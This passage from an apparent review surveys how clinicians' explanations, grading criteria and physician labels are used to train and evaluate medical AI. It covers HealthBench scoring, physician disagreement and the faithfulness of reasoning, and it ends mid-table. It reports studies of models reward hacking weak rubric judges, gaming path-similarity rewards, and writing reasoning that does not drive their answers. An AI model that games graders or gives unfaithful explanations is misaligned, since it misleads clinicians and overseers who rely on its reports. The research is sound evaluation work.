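Berger and colleagues explain the reversal by what each model had already learned. MedGemma's medical training had taught it to connect the look of an X-ray with a finding, so it could predict the label directly. Qwen had not learned this connection and needed the steps to guide it through the image. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment has only two models, which also differ in size and design.

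Qwen's gain looks more modest in the detailed scores. The twelve-step checklist led the model to report many more findings, but they were no more likely to be correct. With labels only, Qwen found 19.9% of the findings, and 33.3% of those it reported were correct. With the checklist, it found 43.6%, and 32.2% of those it reported were correct.

The explanation is weaker for MedGemma, because steps that merely repeated what the model knew should have done no harm. Before any fine-tuning, MedGemma's micro F1 was 0.498 when prompted for the twelve steps and 0.524 when prompted for a narrative. Every fine-tuned version scored lower, including the one trained only on labels. The MedGemma results therefore show which training text lowered the score least. Much of the drop after training on the narrative came from formatting errors that made answers unreadable. If those answers were scored as finding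 nothing, the narrative version's micro F1 on the readable ones would be about 0.44, close to the score for labels only.

Rationales might still have helped on unfamiliar X-rays, as highlights did in the work by Joshi and colleagues. On images from the US National Institutes of Health, fine-tuning on brief reasoning raised MedGemma's macro F1 from 0.243 to 0.299. Berger and colleagues take this as a sign that the rationales taught principles that carry over between hospitals. But more than four fifths of the gain came from one finding, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), on which MedGemma had scored zero before. The team had chosen the training X-rays so that every finding appeared in at least 5% of them. Labels alone might have raised that score too, but the team did not test the labels-only version on these images.

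### When an explanation adds information

A labeled case already contains a lot of information, so an explanation that only restates it is of little use to a model with many examples. Two datasets by clinicians suggest what kind of explanation adds more.

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees talking through chest X-rays while using a cursor to trace the areas they were looking at. The 103,592 recordings took about 11,900 hours in all. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same X-rays with different accompanying text and tested it on 600 others.

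| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Reasoning by GPT-5.2 | 25.0% |
| Existing radiology reports | 50.5% |
| Radiologists' spoken reasoning | 52.3% |
| Spoken reasoning and traced areas | 62.7% |

Training on the radiologists' reasoning worked far better than training on GPT-5.2's. But it produced only 11 more correct answers on 600 X-rays than training on the reports, which hospitals had already paid for, and chance could explain that difference. Half of the test X-rays were normal, so a program that called all of them normal would have scored 50%.

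Adding the traced areas, which show where on the image a finding is, brought another 10 points. Labels don't contain this information, and reports describe it only roughly. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the two test collections, mainly because the model stopped reporting disease on normal X-rays. No version was trained on labels alone.

*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did include one. Three doctors drew boxes around signs of dementia on about 12,000 brain images, described them and graded them on standard scales. Models trained on all of this were 10% to 15% more accurate than models trained only on the diagnosis. The grades probably matter a great deal, because a score for how much part of the brain has shrunk is itself a label closely tied to the diagnosis.

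The evidence is limited because the test images came from only nine patients. The work took about 2,100 hours. The public collection behind it covers 461 patients and includes dementia ratings, but the researchers used only 64 of those patients. A model trained only on diagnoses could probably have learned from many more patients with little extra work, and would have made a fairer comparison.

In both datasets, the most promising additions were facts that a model would struggle to infer from the image and the answer, such as the position of a shadow or the severity of a change. Written reasoning can also supply such facts. Qwen's improvement with the twelve steps suggests that written reasoning helps most when a model starts with little medical knowledge. A developer with a medically trained model and many unlabeled cases has less reason to pay for it.

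Sometimes there are no more cases to label. The registries' full collection of about 1.57 million reports includes only 181 on cancer of the windpipe. The cancer study suggests that highlights may matter more for rare sites. Deleting the highlighted words hardly affected accuracy, but it lowered macro F1 by 1.4 points in the baseline model and 1.8 in the phrase version. When a cancer is this rare, explaining the few known cases may be the only way to get more information from them.

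## HealthBench: physicians write grading criteria, and often disagree

A rationale or highlight explains one known answer, but many questions from patients can be answered well in very different ways. Physicians can still say in advance what any good reply must include, such as the symptoms that call for an ambulance, and what it must leave out. OpenAI collected such statements, called grading criteria, for HealthBench, a test of health conversations that it released in May 2025.

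Grading criteria avoid much of the trouble with merging reasoning paths, because a reply can meet them in any order and by any argument. But they don't show a model how to write a good reply, so a developer training on them must have the model write replies and then score its replies against the criteria.

### From 262 physicians to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark. HealthBench involved 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to *Medmarks*, a language model generated most of the conversations from material that physicians had listed. OpenAI filtered these for relevance and realism, and physicians then wrote criteria for each one.

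A criterion consists of a short text and a number of points, from −10 to +10. Negative points mark something a reply should not do. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports. If criterion *k* carries $p_k$ points and $g_k$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

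$$s = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, g_k}{\sum_k \max(p_k, 0)}.$$

Suppose the man with the adrenal tumor finds some labetalol at home and asks a chatbot whether to take it until his operation. The criteria and points below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him not to take labetalol unless his surgical team agrees | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that labetalol can raise the pressure with this tumor | +5 | Not met | Not met |
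| Tells him to call the surgical team | +4 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need emergency care | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises him to start labetalol now | −9 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A earns 12 of them and scores 0.60. Reply B earns 7 but loses 9, so it scores −0.10. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

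*ClinConsensus* calls this scoring compensatory, because strengths make up for failures. A reply that met the second, third and fourth criteria but never told the man to leave the labetalol alone would also score 0.60. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold, so an answer must cover enough of its criteria to earn credit.

Most criteria apply to only one conversation. OpenAI also defined 34 consensus criteria for critical behavior, such as sending people to emergency care when they need it, and had at least two physicians validate them. A subset called HealthBench Consensus applies these criteria to 3,671 conversations. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations on which models did badly.

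Physicians can agree on a criterion without medical evidence for it. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark built from guidelines, objects that HealthBench doesn't link its criteria to evidence and gives no reason for ranking one point above another. *Position* (2026) tested part of this objection on HealthBench Professional, a successor with 1,135 criteria. After setting aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it found guideline passages supporting 881 of the other 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted 28, didn't cover 67 and acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. A language model matched the criteria to guidelines, and people inspected its work. The result is reassuring about what the criteria require, but not about their point values, because guidelines don't specify whether, for example, the labetalol warning should be worth eight points or five.

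### Physicians' answers, with and without a model's draft

OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies to HealthBench conversations, some from scratch and some starting from a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that with models from September 2024, physicians who edited the models' answers improved them, and physicians who wrote from scratch scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' replies. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) also reports that physicians could improve the older models' replies but did worse than the best models when working alone.

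This reverses the situation in late 2022, when clinicians' answers contained far fewer errors than Med-PaLM's and were sensible training targets. Fine-tuning a 2025 model on replies that physicians wrote from scratch would train it toward answers that score lower on HealthBench than its own.

The measure favors models, though. Physicians rarely answer patients in long chat messages, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a short reply can't meet eleven criteria. In *The effect of using a large language model*, a 2024 study of replies to patients' messages, physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, a model's drafts 169, and the replies that physicians made from those drafts 160. A model trained on the edited replies would thus be learning largely from another model's text. In 11 of 156 assessments, physicians judged that an unedited draft, despite its length, risked severe harm, mostly because it misjudged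 how urgent the situation was.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) later compared physicians with models without relying on a list of criteria. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it considered, including accuracy. The physicians' poor results on HealthBench therefore probably weren't due only to the scoring formula. However, OpenAI was testing its own model and published no adjustment for the length of replies, a factor that had also complicated the result for Med-PaLM 2.

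A physician who can't write a better reply than a model may still notice that the model didn't ask about pregnancy. Physicians can easily turn such observations into grading criteria. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes criteria for measuring later models.

### HealthBench Professional and current scores

Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. According to a chart by OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 out of 100, o3 scored 59.8, and GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 67.2. On the consensus criteria, the same three models scored 88.7, 92.8 and 95.7, which left little room for improvement. Most of the remaining differences came from criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations.

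HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It covers clinicians' use of a chatbot for medical research, writing and documentation, and advice on a patient's care. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations by clinicians to 525. Physicians adjudicated the material in several stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, and other physicians answered tasks in their own specialty as a baseline.

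The scores at launch appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5. This selection should have hurt the models more than the physicians, which makes the models' lead more impressive. On the other hand, *MDIA* points out that a company that sells models designed the test.

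HealthBench Professional includes a correction for length, which the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000).$$

Here ℓ is the number of characters in the answer and *c* is 0.0000294, so every 500 characters above 2,000 lower the score by about 1.5 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, the report uses a larger *c*, 0.0000784. KMed-31B's answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, so the correction lowered its score by 16.5 points, from roughly 42 to 25.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,700 characters, so its score rose by about 2.4 points, from roughly 39 to 41.2, which put it far ahead of KMed-31B.

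In the same test, without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 on HealthBench Professional after the correction, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8. The way an evaluator runs the test can also distort the scores. *MDIA* found that OpenAI's simple-evals program passed only the user's last message to the model, although 115 of the 525 conversations contain a follow-up message that depends on earlier messages.

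### Where physicians disagree

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade models' replies against the same consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed these 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with one criterion, and nearly all cases had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all labels were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only about 0.36.

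Borgohain and Mariathas first asked what makes a label come out as "met" or "not met". They modeled each label as an overall average plus an effect of the physician, an effect of the criterion and a remainder:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon.$$

The variance of each term shows how much it contributes to differences among labels.

| Source | Variance | Share |
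|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few were consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality that both graders recognized, because the model has no term for the reply. The published figures allow a rough division. With two graders, the variance within a case is on average half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 of the total 0.18. So roughly 60 of the 81.8 points reflect physicians judging the same case differently, and the other 20 or so reflect replies they agreed were good or bad.

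Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for what predicts disagreement between physicians. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. The medical field made little difference, and a program that used features such as the length of the reply did only slightly better than guessing. Grading within one's own specialty didn't reduce disagreement either, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received.

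Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. If a parent asks about a baby's fever without giving the baby's age, one more question could remove the uncertainty. More questions can't remove it when a patient asks about a treatment on which good trials conflict.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split between graders |
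|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are the probability of a split divided by the probability of agreement. They were 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 with missing context and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 without uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine ambiguity, the odds ratio was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

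The graders were judging replies, which may explain the seemingly odd result for ambiguity. Two doctors who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a reply should admit the evidence is mixed. But when the baby's age is missing, one may imagine a newborn and want the reply to send the family to hospital at once, while the other imagines a toddler and finds that alarmist. This explanation fits the data, but Borgohain and Mariathas didn't interview the graders.

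### More raters, better instructions or forced agreement

Hiring more raters helps with only some kinds of disagreement. If a physician would grade the same reply differently on another day, averaging over several people removes much of that noise. If physicians hold different standards, adding raters only measures their disagreement more precisely. For example, if 70% of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two graders would disagree 42% of the time. The majority of a nine-physician panel would mark it as met about 90% of the time, but 30% of physicians would still disagree with that grade.

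No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody can yet say which kind of disagreement is more common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's graders were that inconsistent, a large part of their disagreement would be noise. Having physicians regrade a few hundred of their own cases would be cheap and would help settle the question before anyone pays for thousands of extra ratings.

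Rewriting the criteria would probably do little by itself to reduce disagreement, because the criterion being applied hardly predicted whether graders would disagree. This conclusion applies only to the 34 consensus criteria, which physicians had already validated. The tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations may vary more in clarity.

Adding the missing context to the conversations looks more promising. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Still, if physicians had disagreed as rarely on the 3,420 cases with missing context as on those without uncertainty, the overall disagreement rate in the tagged set would have fallen by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. This assumes that the missing context caused the extra disagreement. The drawback for a benchmark is that patients do leave things out, and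 a conversation that includes every detail can't test whether a model asks for missing information.

Forcing a consensus hides physicians' disagreement without resolving it. Suppose one grader thinks a vague reply meets the eight-point criterion for warning about labetalol and the other doesn't. An adjudicator has to award eight points or none. Either way, the record no longer shows the disagreement, and a model whose judgment matches the overruled physician's appears wrong. If the dataset keeps both labels, an evaluator can give the reply four points or report disputed cases separately. Borgohain and Mariathas favor keeping both labels for this reason.

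Keeping both graders' labels also has limits. Two labels give a poor estimate of how divided the profession is, since the share in favor can only be none, half or all. Adjudication is still the better way to correct plain oversights. A short reason from each grader would help separate oversights from differences of opinion, but HealthBench's judgments consist only of the labels "met" or "not met".

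The disagreement also limits how closely we can expect a judge model to match physicians' labels. GPT-4.1 matched them with a macro F1 of 0.709, while physicians matched one another with values between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. A judge at this level is about as good as another physician, but it may grade a model's answers hundreds of thousands of times during training, and the model can learn the judge's grading patterns.

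### Criteria as a reward

A judge model's scores on these criteria can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested this in medicine using criteria specific to each question, a fixed generic list, and a judge that reads the criteria but gives one overall rating. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces the separate lists for each question with a reusable set, and a program picks the relevant criteria each time.

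Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 12,519 medical questions. A program had generated the training criteria from reference answers, so physicians' criteria came in only at the end, when the researchers tested the model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Their reward differs slightly from HealthBench's score:

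$$R = \frac{\sum_{p_k>0} p_k\, g_k + \sum_{p_k<0} |p_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |p_k|}.$$

Avoiding a fault now earns points. In the labetalol example, Reply A gets (12 + 9) / 29 = 0.72 and Reply B gets 7 / 29 = 0.24. An empty reply gets 9 / 29 = 0.31, which is more than Reply B, the dangerous one. In practice, the medical training criteria had only positive points, so the second sum was never used.

The model wrote 16 replies to each question. A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each reply's reward with the others:

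$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Because only differences within a group matter, a judge's occasional mistake can have a large effect. If the 16 replies are nearly alike and the judge wrongly credits one with meeting an extra criterion, training favors that reply over the rest.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training twice, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The model started at about 0.23 on HealthBench. With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, even though the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With the strong judge, it reached about 0.32 and stayed there. Training with criteria can therefore improve a small model's score on physicians' criteria it never trained on, if the judge is good enough.

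At regular points in training, the researchers measured how far the model was fooling the judge by having three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Larger versions of Qwen, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

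Most of the false credit took one of three forms, each about equally common. Applied to the labetalol question, they would look like this:

- A criterion requires the reply to warn against labetalol and to mention the surgical team, and the judge accepts a reply that does only one of these.
- The reply remarks that labetalol "isn't right for everyone", and the judge treats the required warning as implied.
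- The reply discusses side effects of blood pressure drugs in general, and the judge accepts this in place of the specific danger with this tumor.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which judges give high scores for information that a reply doesn't contain. Its medical models performed better when trained with explicit checks for the required content than when trained with fixed criteria.

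A better judge doesn't fix flaws in the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare replies from before and after training with the strong judge. With the criteria, the models chose the trained version on 85.8% of the questions, but when they judged overall quality without the criteria, they chose the untrained version on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

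The probable cause is that people find it easier to list what a reply should include than all the ways it can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in the training criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The model learned to write replies nearly three times as long, with more claims and more false ones. Physicians' criteria are less imbalanced, but 76% of HealthBench's weight still rewards including something. The model's HealthBench score therefore rose, while judges who weren't given criteria thought its replies had become worse. Med-PaLM's forty example answers had a similar but milder effect, with fewer omissions but about as many errors.

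The size of the reversal is less certain. The models that judged without criteria were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short accurate reply. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the habit that training had produced. Physicians didn't make this comparison, and each version of the model came from a single training run.

A length penalty like the one in HealthBench Professional would reduce the incentive to pad replies. It penalizes long replies equally whether or not they are accurate, so it doesn't replace criteria that deduct points for false statements.

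### Similarity to a reference path

Tziakouri and Menolascina rewarded sentence-by-sentence similarity to radiology experts' text, regardless of sentence order. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) compares whole sequences of steps for questions about medical images. Two open models, not clinicians, generated the reference steps, and a third, DeepSeek-R1, filtered out those it classified as wrong.

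The comparison uses dynamic time warping, a technique for matching two sequences that move at different speeds. A program turns each step into a list of numbers, $u_i$ for the model's steps and $v_j$ for the reference's, with the final answer as the last step on each side. It then pairs the steps in order. Every step needs at least one partner and may have several, but the pairing can never go backward. Among all permitted pairings *P*, the program takes the one with the smallest total distance, divides by the number of reference steps *m*, and converts the result into a reward between 0 and 1:

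$$R_{\text{path}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\min_{P}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert\right).$$

Suppose a reference has three steps and the model writes four. The model's first two steps both match the reference's first step, at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, and its other two match at 0.5 and 0.6. The distances add up to 1.8, or 0.6 per reference step, so the reward is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The model gets one more point for a correct answer and one for the right format.

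Gulluk and Gevaert trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, and averaged its accuracy over six datasets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 59.8% |
| The same, then reward for format | 59.4% |
| The same, then reward for format and answer | 65.9% |
| The same, then reward for format, answer and path | 68.9% |

The path reward improved on the answer reward by three points, and accuracy rose on all six datasets. Some of this gain may not come from better reasoning. The path reward treats the final answer as a step, so unlike the answer reward, it also gives partial credit for an answer worded almost like the right one.

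A model can game this reward in different ways than it can game a list of criteria. Padding rarely helps, because each extra sentence must be paired with one in the reference and adds to the distance. But a model can raise its reward by copying the reference's phrasing. Many of the printed references open by naming the type of image and later restate the question, so stock sentences that involve no medical reasoning can increase similarity. A sound argument in a different order, such as one that reaches phenoxybenzamine by elimination, loses reward because sentences must be paired in order.

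Among correctly formatted answers, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because the path reward is less than one point. But when every attempt at a hard question is wrong, the path reward alone ranks them, so training favors the wrong answer that sounds most like the reference.

The references can also be poor models of reasoning. One printed example asks whether a microscope image shows liver tissue. The reference describes liver cells as the evidence to look for but doesn't identify any, and it bases its "Yes" on signs of inflammation in tissue that resembles liver. The example stayed in the dataset because the answer is correct, so a model earns more reward the more closely it matches this argument. Gulluk and Gevaert didn't test for any of these tricks. Training another version on references taken from the wrong questions would show how much of the three-point gain comes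 from the style of the references rather than their reasoning.

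## Whether the learned explanations are sound, useful and faithful

Suppose a model recommends phenoxybenzamine for the man with the adrenal tumor and writes out the three steps about the tumor, the blood vessels and the risk of labetalol. Each step is medically correct. The explanation is also useful, because a surgeon who had planned to start labetalol might change the prescription after reading it. But the model may have picked the drug only because "pheochromocytoma" and "phenoxybenzamine" often appear together in medical text. The explanation would then be plausible, since an expert finds it convincing, but not faithful, since it doesn't reflect what led the model to its answer. An explanation can be correct and useful without being faithful, so researchers test the three properties separately.

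### Explaining a diagnosis and its uncertainty

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, fine-tuned four open 70-billion-parameter models on 17,057 hospital notes. The resulting ConfiDx models diagnose a patient, explain the diagnosis, and recognize and explain uncertainty. Uncertainty here means only that the note doesn't meet the published criteria for the disease. In one example, a note suggests acute liver failure but doesn't meet the criterion that the patient has no history of cirrhosis, so a sudden worsening of cirrhosis is also possible.

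The training explanations rest on diagnostic criteria that committees had agreed on, but clinicians wrote little of the text themselves. The researchers collected the criteria from professional associations, and a group of language models working together marked the evidence in most of the notes that met the criteria. To create uncertain cases, the researchers hid some of this evidence in half of the notes. Experts checked that the diagnosis still held, and people annotated a sample to measure their agreement with the models.

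The table shows scores on notes from the same hospital. The post-training figures in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentage gains.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the diagnosis, Med42-70B | 0.446 | 0.641 |
| Explaining the diagnosis, DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.563 | 0.705 |
| Recognizing uncertain notes, all four models | 0.057 at best | 0.594 to 0.658 |
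| Explaining the uncertainty, all four models | 0.017 on average | 0.214 to 0.245 |

Even after training, the models missed or got wrong at least three quarters of the explanations of uncertainty. To explain uncertainty, a model has to notice that evidence is missing and then name what is missing. Dividing the last row by the one above it suggests that when the models noticed missing evidence, they named it correctly a little over a third of the time. They also wrongly flagged some notes whose evidence was complete. If the same model had both the best recognition score and the best F1 score (0.709), it flagged about 20% of those notes.

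Repeating training notes improved the models' ability to notice missing evidence more than their ability to explain diagnoses. A model tuned on a random 10% of the training notes, about 1,700, recognized only 14.7% of the uncertain cases. When the researchers duplicated a sample of this size until the training set was back to its full size, recognition rose to 53.3%, while the score for explaining diagnoses rose only from 0.541 to 0.586. A fairly small set of annotated notes may therefore be enough to teach a model to look for missing evidence. The skill transferred only partly to other settings. Scores for explaining uncertainty averaged 0.162 on notes from another hospital and ranged from 0.142 to 0.187 on diseases absent from the training data.

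Two physicians graded explanations from two of the models on a five-point scale, and a third settled their disagreements. After tuning, correctness grades for explanations of diagnoses rose from mostly 2s and 3s to mostly 3s and 4s. On 100 uncertain notes, the untuned models' explanations of the uncertainty got the lowest grade 69 and 75 times. The tuned models' explanations got more than a 2 on 50 and 53 of the notes, so about half still got a 1 or a 2. The grades depend on how much of the reference explanation a model matched, so, like reasoning recall, they can fail to reflect a false statement added to otherwise correct reasons.

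### Fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses

Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, examined how explanations change as a diagnosis gets harder. They took 40 rare cases from published reports, and clinicians made five versions of each by removing the most telling clues step by step. Two licensed physicians and two senior interns then gave 5,600 scores to reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a smaller model trained for medical reasoning.

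GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95.0% of the cases correctly from the full reports, but only 32.5% from the versions with the fewest clues. On those versions, it scored 0.881 out of 1 for clear communication and 0.453 for diagnostic precision. Its score for depth of justification never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because nobody can reliably identify a rare disease without the main clues. But the explanations remained fluent and confident when the evidence no longer supported them, which is a more serious fault.

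In 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers, the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning. Ajmal and colleagues call this a mismatch between reasoning and output, but a program searched the text for the diagnosis, so the count includes cases where the model considered the correct diagnosis and rejected it. The finding still suggests that a clinician who reads the reasoning could sometimes recover the correct diagnosis when the final answer is wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning contained the correct diagnosis less often, in 44 of 100 wrong answers, and raters scored its explanations lower than GPT-4o-mini's on every quality they assessed.

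The researchers also took 142 outputs that human raters had scored 0.25 or lower and gave them, with the correct diagnoses, to four automated judges, all small models. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. In one case, the reasoning contained signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the final answer placed the blockage in the first part of the intestine, and the judges gave it full marks. Larger models may be stricter. Fluent text may also mislead human reviewers, such as the one in the MedChain audit.

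### A randomized experiment with 101 radiologists

A correct explanation may not change anyone's decision. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each (2,020 assessments). Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of AI advice. GPT-4 wrote all the advice from ordinary prompts, and the researchers did not train it on clinicians' explanations.

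The table's third column gives the difference from the group without AI in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was right or wrong.

| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
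| List of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Chain-of-thought | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations clearly did better than those without AI. They beat the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations improved performance by helping radiologists recognize the model's mistakes. The comparison with the list group supports that account, but the comparison with the bare-diagnosis group does not, because radiologists given a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those given chain-of-thought explanations. The evidence on wrong advice is also limited, since the chain-of-thought version was wrong on only four cases.

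More accurate advice explains part of the benefit. The chain-of-thought version was right on one more case out of 20 than the bare version. Radiologists followed correct chain-of-thought advice more than nine times in ten, so that one case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points.

To separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice, the researchers also looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. The published percentages are consistent with only eight such cases. Accuracy on them was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 95.8% with a list and 94.0% with chain-of-thought, and the chain-of-thought explanations had no significant effect. But a regression on the full set of cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favored chain-of-thought. The experiment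 is good evidence that this kind of advice helped radiologists, but it doesn't establish how much the reasoning itself contributed.

An example printed by Spitzer and colleagues suggests how the reasoning could help. A woman who has been blind in one eye for years has a mass behind that eye and tumors in her liver and spine. The list puts "metastatic carcinoma" first and doesn't include melanoma. The chain-of-thought version treats the long blindness as a sign that the cancer began in the eye and correctly concludes that it is melanoma. But the printed explanation also cites "Pathological Confirmation", which is unsound because the case description gives no pathology result, only that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue.

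Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so asking users which explanation they prefer would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

In a test of ConfiDx, specialists first diagnosed 200 patients, then saw ConfiDx's response to each diagnosis. With its help, they recognized uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better. This improvement may partly reflect specialists adopting ConfiDx's way of writing explanations, because the reference answers followed the same criteria it was trained on. ConfiDx contradicted 28 of their 38 wrong diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 right ones, but their diagnostic accuracy barely changed, so they apparently did not act on many of these warnings.

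### Why imitation does not ensure faithfulness

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the answer from both the question and the clinician's rationale, but it could use the question alone. When the question contains enough information, the loss would be just as low, because the rationale and the answer always agree in the training data. No training example has a question that points to phenoxybenzamine and a rationale that points to labetalol, which would reveal which of the two the model follows. The rest of the loss rewards reproducing the clinician's words. Reasoning recall doesn't test the link between an explanation and an answer either.

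Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this approach, and *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted such tests to models fine-tuned on medical and other data. In one test, researchers cut the reasoning short after each step and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of three steps, the last two probably didn't determine it.

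### Editing the reasoning or the question

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these medical tests, on 14 models and four sets of exam questions. They edited the models' reasoning by deleting steps, swapping key words or changing the order, and had the models continue from the edited text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Nine models also answered without writing any reasoning, and their median accuracy was about the same.

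The researchers then edited the questions. One asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the answer is acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. The table below shows the results across 11 open models for edits to a patient's age or sex, to the severity of a condition, or to whether a finding was present. The two cells on the diagonal from "mentioned" to "changed" follow from the published totals.

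| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |
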